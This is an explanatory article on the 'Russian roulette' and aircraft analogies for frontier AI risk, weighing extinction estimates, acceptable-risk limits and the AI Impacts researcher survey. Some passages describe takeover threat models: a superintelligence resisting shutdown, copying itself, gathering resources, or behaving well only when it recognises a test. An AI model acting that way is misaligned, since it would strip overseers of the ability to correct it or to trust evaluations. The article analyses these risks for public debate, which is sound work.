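# The Russian roulette analogy for frontier AI development and its rebuttals

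## What the Russian roulette comparison claims and where it came from

The Russian roulette analogy is a criticism of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Staff at several of these companies say the technology they are working towards might kill everyone, but they continue to work on it. Critics call this Russian roulette with other people's lives. In the game, a player loads one cartridge into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, puts the muzzle to their own head and pulls the trigger. With a fair spin, the chance of dying is one in six, or about 17 percent.

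### What the developers are building

A frontier AI developer is a company building the most capable AI systems of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, come up most often in this dispute. The critics worry because the work is heading toward superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Many people say AGI (artificial general intelligence) instead, and in this debate they usually mean superintelligence or a step just short of it.

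The argument that such a system would kill people starts from how developers make it. They train it on data, which does not let them write its behaviour line by line. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made this point in September 2026 and added that current systems often misbehave severely. A system with slightly wrong goals is a nuisance as long as people can correct it. They may lose that ability once it out-thinks them in every area, since it could foresee attempts to switch it off, keep copies of itself in many places and gather resources for whatever it is pursuing. People might die as a side effect, even if the system has no malice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a World Economic Forum podcast that the task is to "retain power over something more powerful than you forever".

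Extinction risk here means the probability that AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential catastrophe" is broader and also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Speakers switch between the two. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is the broader notion, while a colleague quoted below wrote of AI killing all humans. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. It was insider slang until September 2026, when lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people began asking about it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

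### The argument in premises

Without the revolver, the argument is short:

1. Frontier AI developers admit that what they are building has a real chance of killing everyone.
2. Nobody may take such a chance with other people's lives.
3. So the developers should stop, and if they will not, someone should stop them.

The Russian roulette comparison is meant to support the argument's second premise, that it is wrong to impose such a chance of death on others. Most people need no theory to see that a man who spins a revolver's cylinder and fires at a stranger does wrong, even if the chamber turns out to be empty, and the critics want AI companies judged the same way. Without qualification, though, the premise is too strong. Every driver imposes some chance of death on pedestrians, and hardly anyone would ban driving for that reason alone. A defender therefore has to say what "such a chance"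 means. It could mean a chance above a certain size, a chance of everyone dying at once, or a chance that someone takes for their own profit or without asking. These are different arguments, and one can fail even if another succeeds.

The first line of argument is about what developers believe. A September 2026 Current Affairs essay makes it in its title, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The argument counts against developers whether or not the risk is real, because someone who fires a gun he thinks is loaded is not excused if it turns out to be empty. It is a weaker reason for a government to step in. A government need not share the developers' beliefs and would want its own evidence that the risk is real, though the developers' word is surely some evidence.

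The third line also does not follow directly from the second. Stopping these players protects people only if it lowers the chance that anyone fires, which depends on who else has a revolver.

### From Nautilus to New Delhi

Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the comparison in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, published in the magazine Nautilus on 2 August 2023. They wrote that even "safer AI", by which they mean AI that its makers have tried to imbue with benevolence, would be Russian roulette with humanity "but with a live round in almost every chamber". On a six-shooter, that means rounds in five of the six chambers, or 83 percent.

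Hunt and Yampolskiy base the analogy on the argument that nobody can control a superintelligence, even in principle. Control, they say, requires the ability to explain the system's choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions, and a person who could predict how a superintelligence will pursue its goals would have to be as intelligent as it is. That last step looks doubtful as a general rule. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves but still knows that they will stay on the board. Hunt and Yampolskiy would presumably answer that a superintelligence has no comparable limits. They also put the burden of proof on the companies and do not accept merely probable safety when the stakes are this high. Their argument does not depend on what developers say about the danger of their products.

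Russell's version focuses more on private profit and the lack of government control. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he has worked on AI for over 40 years, published one of the field's standard textbooks in 1995 and founded a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. In April 2024 he spoke at a media roundtable of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* quotes him calling it unacceptable that private entities play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". He gave no odds there. He objected that governments have no enforceable way to prevent people from building unsafe systems.

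In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Russell directed the charge at governments. He told the news agency AFP that for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty". Courthouse News ran the interview as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. The headline over Bove's article the next day described the executives as playing roulette, which is fair but shifts the blame to them. Russell believes that each head of a major AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do it alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried, and he said that some of them had told him so in private. In his account, the fault lies with governments because they have the power to make all the companies disarm together.

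### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned in a thread of seven posts on the social network X. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", which refers to gambling in general rather than Russian roulette. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

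The thread bore on the first premise of the roulette argument. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, and that executives tone this down for the press, in posts reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). This was one man's account of his colleagues' views, but then some of them replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above one in ten. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that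 more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hunt and Yampolskiy had argued from theory, and Russell partly from private conversations, but from September 2026 critics could also quote serving employees by name.

Some sceptics see such an admission as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports both that suspicion and Coxon's denial that this was a "marketing stunt". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had no stake in talking up the company's value. This answers the charge that he was advertising, but it does not show that the belief is true.

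Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI hype, was about right in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He credited Coxon with showing what people inside the two companies think, but rejected the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) went further in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, arguing that any AI strong enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This seems the weaker objection, because clever people often enough lack goodwill. Franzen is much more afraid of the humans who will use AI to hurt other humans. Both articles dispute what the developers believe, but the first premise requires only that the developers have stated those beliefs, which they have.

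### A ban, a pause or rules

People who share the image of the gamble do not agree on what should follow from it.

Hunt and Yampolskiy want a pause "now". They say they would have supported OpenAI if it had stopped developing more powerful language models and spent all its computing power on aligning systems of limited ability. But if control is impossible in principle, it is hard to see what could end the pause, so their position comes close to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who treat doom as nearly certain in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), writes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a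 very long delay.

Russell asks for regulation. He told the World Economic Forum podcast that companies should not build AGI unless they already have a way to keep control of it, a condition they could in principle meet. At the ITU roundtable, he wanted technical standards to require mathematical proof that a system will not cross certain red lines, among them copying itself without permission, hacking into critical infrastructure and advising terrorists on biological weapons. This rule would work much like a ban until a company could supply such a proof for a frontier system, and that company could then go ahead.

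Coxon's position is less clear. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that he left the essential question unanswered and mainly appealed to fellow researchers to call for different conditions. But his sixth post said that a fix might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and his fifth objected to private companies launching the last stage of the race on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Yet Amodei's own plan, published the day before, was to "pace" development, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo points out, the two men agree only on the diagnosis.

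Politicians were quicker to propose bans. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Within about two days of the thread, according to another Fortune article (2026), a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

### The replies, and where the comparison could fail

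Those who reject the comparison have four main replies. The first is that superintelligence might cure diseases and make people far richer, while a Russian roulette player wins little beyond staying alive. The second is that not building it isn't safe either, because people are dying anyway and humanity faces other dangers. Bostrom would therefore rather compare superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The third is that developers can stop later if the warning signs get worse, whereas nobody can stop a trigger pull halfway. The fourth is that others will build it anyway, so a careful company that quits leaves development to careless ones. Marks says developers carry on because of this belief and commercial incentives.

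Each reply picks out a place where building AI may differ from firing a revolver. There are seven such places.

- The odds: anyone can count six chambers, but nobody can count them for AI. None of the statements above puts the risk at one in six.
- The stake, which in the game is one life. Here it is everyone alive, and on some views also everyone who would have lived later.
- The prize, and whether any prize could be large enough.
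- The alternative. A player who refuses the revolver goes home about as safe as before, and it is not obvious that humanity would.
- The number of rounds. Superintelligence may be a single pull of the trigger or a long series of them, and surviving one round may or may not teach the players something about the next.
- Whose head the gun is pointing at. The ordinary player risks their own, and Russell's complaint is that AI companies risk everybody's.
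- How many players there are, and whether one of them can make anybody safer by leaving the table.

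## The odds in the revolver and the odds given for AI

One round in six chambers is a 16.7 percent risk. A risk estimate of 10 percent for AI is equivalent to one round in ten chambers, 5 percent to one in 20, and 1 percent to one in 100. An estimate of one in three is equivalent to two rounds in a six-chamber revolver.

It is harder to tell what event each estimate is for. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a higher figure for the same event at a summit in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave two figures in a November lecture, neither of them for extinction. Wilkins (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. For the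 low estimates, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and sceptic, and the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Metaculus users put human extinction or near-extinction from all causes at 5 percent by 2100, and AI accounts for about three of those five points.

| Who and when | Event | Time span | Estimate | Loaded chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | not stated | about 50% | 1 in 2 |
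| Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 33% | 1 in 3 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | a listener is dead, enslaved or caught in collateral damage | 1 year | maybe 20% | 1 in 5 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | above 10% | more than 1 in 10 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | extinction or near-extinction through AI | by 2100 | about 3% | 1 in 33 |
| LeCun, undated | "doom" from AI | not stated | below 0.01% | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
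| Older: Dario Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | 25% | 1 in 4 |
| Older: Elon Musk, 2024 | catastrophic harm from AI | not stated | 20% | 1 in 5 |
| Older: Geoffrey Hinton, after 2023 | human extinction through AI | 30 years | 10–20% | 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 |
| Older: Sundar Pichai, by 2025 | catastrophic harm from AI | not stated | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Older: Toby Ord, 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI | by 2100 | about 10% | 1 in 10 |

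Amodei gave his figure to Axios, which also reports Hinton's. Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI. The commentator Andrew Doyle gives the time span for Hinton's figure. The figures for Musk and for Pichai, who runs Google, come from Whitworth's (2025) interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Ord, a philosopher, put the total risk from all causes at one in six, or about 17%, which matches the odds in the game, but AI accounted for only about 10 of those percentage points.

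The figures in the estimate column can't be used to rank these people, because they cover different periods and outcomes. Christiano's 20 percent for a single year looks much higher than Turner's one in three over ten, but it includes outcomes in which people survive. The best-known survey of AI researchers, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and a person could think disempowerment much more likely than extinction. Figures for the same person can also differ widely between sources. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Hinton at about 50 percent, at least two and a half times what Axios reports.

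Most of these figures also combine the chance that someone pulls the trigger with the chance of disaster if they do. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models "low". He worries about future systems that could improve themselves, so his figure already allows for the chance that nobody builds one within ten years. If he put that chance at one half (he hasn't said), "above 10 percent" would mean above 20 percent once such a system exists.

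*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates the overall chance of doom from the chance once someone has built powerful AI. It describes four ways for humanity to survive: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, the systems have goals that leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the four chances of failure multiplied together, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have already failed. If each chance is one half, the product is one in 16, or about 6 percent. The first two safeguards only affect whether anyone builds the systems. Once someone has, the other two remain and the chance of doom is one in four, which is the figure a critic of the developers needs. A person with a p(doom) of 6 percent may therefore think that building the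 systems is more dangerous than Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six.

The same calculation gives LeCun's 0.01 percent if each safeguard has only a one in ten chance of failing. Cappelen and colleagues argue that nobody can reasonably be confident enough in the survival stories to rule out a significant risk. However, they are considering a span of a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as doom. Being 90 percent sure that scientists will hit a barrier they can't overcome is hard to defend over that span, but much easier to defend over ten years.

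### One round in twenty, or one gun in twenty

The odds of a revolver follow from how it is built and loaded, whereas an estimate of AI risk is a judgement about a fact that nobody yet knows. Two well-informed people can give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand without either making a calculation error.

A 5 percent risk could therefore describe two different guns. One has 20 chambers and a single round, and someone has spun the cylinder. The other comes from a crate of 20 revolvers, of which 19 are empty and one is fully loaded, and nobody knows which of them it is. Many researchers seem to mean something closer to the second. Superintelligence built with today's methods may be reliably safe or reliably lethal, and the 5 percent measures their doubt about which. Axios similarly calls a 10 percent p(doom) inside a lab shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

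The difference doesn't matter to someone who faces only one pull of the trigger. Either gun has a 5 percent chance of killing them, so "it's probably completely safe" is no better an excuse than "it's only one chamber".

Before the shot, it matters a good deal. Opening up the first gun confirms that the odds are one in 20 and leaves them there, and the only way to improve them is to take the round out. Opening up the second settles everything. In 19 cases out of 20 the owner learns that the gun is harmless, and in the remaining case puts it down. If AI is like the gun from the crate, then firing before looking is a worse mistake than the bare 5 percent suggests, because a look could have removed the whole risk. (The two guns also differ in what a survivor learns from the first shot, which matters only if there is a second.)

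Real inspections are imperfect. Suppose a test catches a loaded gun 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags an empty one 10 percent of the time. A gun that passes is then about 1.2 percent likely to be loaded, and a gun that fails is about 30 percent likely to be, so even a mediocre test is worth running. But if loaded guns pass as often as empty ones, the estimate for a gun that passes stays at 5 percent. The same problem could arise with AI, since a system clever enough to be dangerous might behave well when it recognises a test. Russell, asked under oath whether anyone can reliably put a percentage on the extinction risk, said it was very difficult, partly "because we don't understand how these systems work", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. The comparison with the crate is a good argument for inspecting AI systems, but it does not show that anyone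 can yet do so.

Another difference is that a revolver's odds are fixed, while the odds for AI may still change with the choices people make. Turner said of his one in three that "it depends on what we do next", and Christiano's even odds apply only to the fastest and easiest route.

### One in 100 million

Russell proposes to judge the developers against the level of risk that people would accept as reasonable. In his testimony of 2 December 2025, given before the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said this limit is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He put the estimates of Amodei, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in the same range as a 25 percent estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The journalist Tanit Koch reports a lower figure from Russell, who told her that some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in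 ten.

He has justified the limit in two ways. In the testimony, he compared AI with asteroids and said the risk from AI should be no greater than the background risk people already face from space. He told Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

Against a limit of one in 100 million, a 5 percent risk is too high by a factor of five million:

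0.05 ÷ 0.00000001 = 5,000,000

Russell would allow one round in a revolver with 100 million chambers. At a 5 percent risk, five million of those chambers would be loaded. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", but a 10 percent risk is ten million times his limit. The figures probably differ because the limit applies to each year. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the limit. Spread over a decade, it is about 1 percent a year, or a million times the limit. For a single launch, ten million is the right factor because the whole risk falls in one year.

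Both justifications have weaknesses. People have had little choice about living with the risk from asteroids, so their living with it is weak evidence of what they would agree to. Sources also differ on the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown. Koch puts it at one in a million a year, ten times Whitworth's figure. Russell makes the limit for extinction only ten to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which is surprisingly little for an event that would kill everyone on earth.

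*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* derives a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, under which it is unacceptable to run a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. The world's population is more than a billion times larger than that group, and dividing the limit by a billion gives one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵). The paper concludes that an acceptable yearly risk of global catastrophe must be far below even this. Russell's limit is at least ten million times higher.

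The exact limit hardly affects whether 5 percent is too high. If Russell's limit were a thousand times looser, at one in 100,000, a 5 percent risk would still be 5,000 times the limit. The more important question is whether a limit of this kind should apply at all when the activity might also bring enormous benefits. Even Russell's own example involves a benefit. According to Koch, people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards.

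The demand for quantified safeguards may be the harder one to meet. Reactor engineers can calculate a risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has such rates for superintelligence, and a developer's confidence is no substitute. Even if a developer's safety argument implied a risk of one in a billion, the argument might contain a mistake, and few arguments about new technology are 99.999999 percent certain to be free of one. To meet Russell's limit, a developer would have to understand its systems far better than anyone does now. In February 2026 he asked governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV, so lesser harms could have looser limits.

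### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think the probabilities used in these calculations have no basis. Russell himself testified that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates come from, and he supposed that Acemoglu's was a best guess. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls calibrating such a figure "daunting".

The most systematic complaint is by Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Benthall, who builds software for modelling large systems of interacting agents, breaks risk into three factors: the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. He thinks the AI debate leaves all three vague. "AI" is too loose a name for a hazard. The exposure becomes unclear once someone adds "or similarly bad outcomes", as Marks did, because it is hard to think of anything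 as bad as extinction. On vulnerability, the usual scenarios depend on something other than AI, such as an engineered virus or nuclear weapons, and whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for virologists. Benthall argues that if such a virus is possible, people might eventually build it without AI, and that the sensible response is to invest in public health and in liability rules for anyone who makes one.

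Benthall is right that a percentage with no breakdown behind it is hard to check. But in his virus argument he passes quickly over the word "later". A weapon that a few state laboratories might manage in 50 years is a different danger from one that thousands of people could make next year, before any defences exist. Benthall also concedes that the argument does not cover Hinton's scenario, in which AI dominates humanity for its own ends rather than as somebody's tool. For that he wants research on how far people could sabotage the supply of energy and components that such a system needs, and on who would pay its running costs. These are good questions, and until someone answers them, the estimate should be wide, but not necessarily low.

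In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks Hubinger's warning is really about one kind of program, which repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and carries it out. The dangerous ones have hacking tools, a model stripped of its safeguards and few checks on what they do, and they run for days without human supervision. Newport doubts that such programs can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence, because the abilities of language models are too uneven. That is also a judgement about an unknown fact, and he gives no odds for it. Yet he makes much the same demand as the people he thinks are exaggerating, without relying on a p(doom). He wants the companies to stop making these programs more powerful because they could do great harm well short of extinction.

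Critics of the developers reply that not knowing how many rounds are in the gun is hardly a reason to fire it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who think experts' warnings are probably unfounded should give them weight. It quotes Russell's comparison of the optimists to people driving towards a cliff who say they are "bound to run out of gas before we get there".

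The answer works against anyone who treats "unknown" as "zero", but on its own it would also count against new vaccines and physics experiments. Nobody can strictly rule out that one of those will end the world, and people rightly carry on with most of them. There has to be some positive reason to suspect a bullet, which brings back the question of how much suspicion is reasonable. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* suggests a minimum for part of it. It argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, so reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. A commenter replied that it might come in any of a great many decades, so the starting probability for the next one should be tiny. That reasoning treats every decade as alike, which seems a poor guide to one in which several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.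 But the 1 percent is only the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it kills anyone.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses what an outsider can do about all this in an October 2026 blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and given up mathematical research for AI safety, had asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers, who had always worried more about climate change, accepted because he did not know how worried he should be about AI.

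Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people immediately, the next holds the standard replies, and each further layer replies to the one below. He found that his own objections had all been in the bottom layer. In January 2025, for example, he had argued to Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. A usual reply is that a chess program takes your queen without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. This method shows which reasons for dismissing the risk still hold after a reply, but it doesn't convert what remains into a percentage. Gowers writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position, and hopes only to nudge some readers towards taking the problem seriously.

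He also admits that part of him had resisted looking. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He says this is not an extreme estimate in some circles.

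## The aircraft version and the survey behind it

Since 2023, many critics have preferred to compare AI to an aircraft rather than to Russian roulette. The revolver in Russian roulette serves no purpose except the game, while an aircraft takes people somewhere they want to go, and engineers design it and regulators inspect it before anyone buys a ticket.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made this version popular. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded the Center for Humane Technology with Raskin to campaign against the harms of social media and AI. In a 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma", they said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct from failing to control AI. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, they compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 percent chance that "everybody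 goes down". They added that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane". The Center for Humane Technology lists the claim about researchers first among the talk's major takeaways.

Raskin used the comparison again on NBC, four months after ChatGPT came out. The presenter, Lester Holt, answered, "Leave me at the gate!" Moments earlier, Holt had asked for Raskin's own view of the risk, and Raskin had said he didn't know.

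Russell's version of the aircraft analogy gives no odds of a crash. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Russell asked a London audience that September whether they would board a plane nobody had ever tested. "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems," he said. He wanted governments to take any system that crossed a red line off the market at once and fine its developer 10 percent of annual revenue.

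By 2026, some versions of the analogy had company insiders give the warning. In one, the airline's chief executive tells passengers that they will very probably arrive safely, but that nobody fully understands aerospace science, any plane might fall out of the sky at any time, and the airline's profits depend on their making the trip. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-10 odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft and admitting that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) replaced the survey with Hinton's estimate.

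The speech in the aisle is funny because no airline would allow it, but AI executives do talk about catastrophe in public. Gioino (2026) explains in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that airlines avoid even the word "safety" in their advertising. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying or maintenance work, since any of these might make people think of a crash.

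### What AI Impacts asked

The claim about half of AI researchers comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran between June and August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, a rate of 17 percent. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions.

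The question behind the slogan went to a subset of respondents, and 162 people answered it. They estimated the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, and 81 people, or half, answered 10 percent or more.

AI Impacts also asked more general questions, and it repeated the survey in 2023 with a much larger group:

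| Outcome | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | (new in 2023) | 655, 5%, 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |

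Harris and Raskin chose the question with the highest median. That median is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the first outcome in the table cannot be more likely than the second. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise, since different random groups answered the two questions, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one. Holt was more careful in his introduction on NBC, saying that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which matches the last question in the table. In 2022, 48 percent of those who answered that question gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave zero.

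The slogan also left out the words about disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Harris and Raskin described only a crash, though an aircraft that might either kill its passengers or permanently take away their freedom to make decisions would still be one to avoid.

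The 2022 question also had no time limit. A flight is over in hours, while a researcher who answered 10 percent might have been thinking of the next three centuries.

The slogan understates what the researchers said in one respect. A passenger who trusts every engineer equally should use the average of their estimates. If half the engineers say 10 percent and the other half say zero, the average is 5 percent. The actual average on this survey question was 20 percent, because some people gave very high answers.

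### Eighty-one people

The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the slogan false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for the count of 81 respondents and says it is quite a stretch to present them, some of them students, as half of all AI researchers. She also objects to the low response rate and to the organisers' ties to groups that worry about extinction.

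The survey's low response rate is a more serious problem than its small sample. If the 162 people were a random sample of a large population, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the slogan would still be roughly right. But the 17 percent who responded may not think like the 83 percent who didn't.

Grace has a fairly good answer to that. The invitation to the 2023 survey did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's, so an excess of worried respondents cannot explain that figure.

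But the same finding weakens the analogy. One of the options these respondents could choose came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who can't remember thinking about a danger is not comparable to an engineer who has checked an aircraft's wings.

The 2023 edition was large enough to settle the question of sample size. This time AI Impacts emailed authors from six leading conferences and journals, reaching 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people responded (15 percent). On the control question, the median was again 10 percent, and 51 percent of respondents gave at least that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share giving at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent across all four questions. Grace has since run a 2024 edition, but had not published its results when she replied to her critics in October 2025.

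Other surveys give a different impression. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most were not fixed on existential threats, though Grace points out that the survey had a response rate of only 4 percent. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fake news, which already exists. In Grace's own 2023 survey, 86 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

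Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2023. In that year, 35 percent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the results don't cleanly measure a change in opinion.

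### How safe an ordinary flight is

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures air safety by asking how likely a person with a boarding pass is to die on the flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his latest figures, which cover 2018 to 2022. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings. A 10 percent risk is larger by a factor of 1.37 million:

0.10 × 13,700,000 = 1,370,000

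A person who took one such flight every day would need almost 4,000 years to build up a 10 percent chance of dying in a crash.

Aircraft designers work to a stricter limit. American and European regulators expect any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour, or one in 100 million over a ten-hour flight. Russell sets the same limit of one in 100 million for extinction risk over a whole year, so his demand is no more unusual than what regulators already require for a part such as the rudder.

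| Standard | Risk | 10 percent is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Death per boarding, worldwide, 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 35,000 |
| Death per boarding, worldwide, 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.37 million |
| Death per boarding, countries with the better safety records, 2018–2022 | about 1 in 80 million | 8 million |
| Design limit for one kind of catastrophic failure, per flight hour | about 1 in 1 billion | 100 million |

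The gaps are so wide that most of the dispute over the survey hardly matters. Even if the researchers overestimated the danger a thousandfold and the true risk is 0.01 percent, LeCun's upper limit, that is still 1,370 times the risk of boarding a flight, and no airline would be allowed to sell tickets at that level of risk.

In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of death by lightning. A drop of that size would turn 10 percent into roughly one in 10 million, about the risk of an ordinary flight. Grace doubts that her respondents were confused in this way. She knows of only one study that has shown the effect, and a person who means one in a million would presumably type 0 or 1 percent rather than 5. Researchers who have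 thought a lot about the subject also give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. These are decent reasons to think the true opinion of the field is nowhere near one in 10 million, but it is still an opinion and not a measurement of the risk.

### Where the aircraft fits and where it doesn't

The survey's respondents had published papers on machine learning, but unlike the engineers in the story, who built the plane, many had presumably never worked on a frontier system. They also answered before ChatGPT existed, about "future" systems that nobody had designed. A closer analogy would be asking everyone who has published on aeronautics about the aircraft of some later decade. This weakens the critics' case, since the slogan gets much of its force from the idea that the builders know the plane firsthand.

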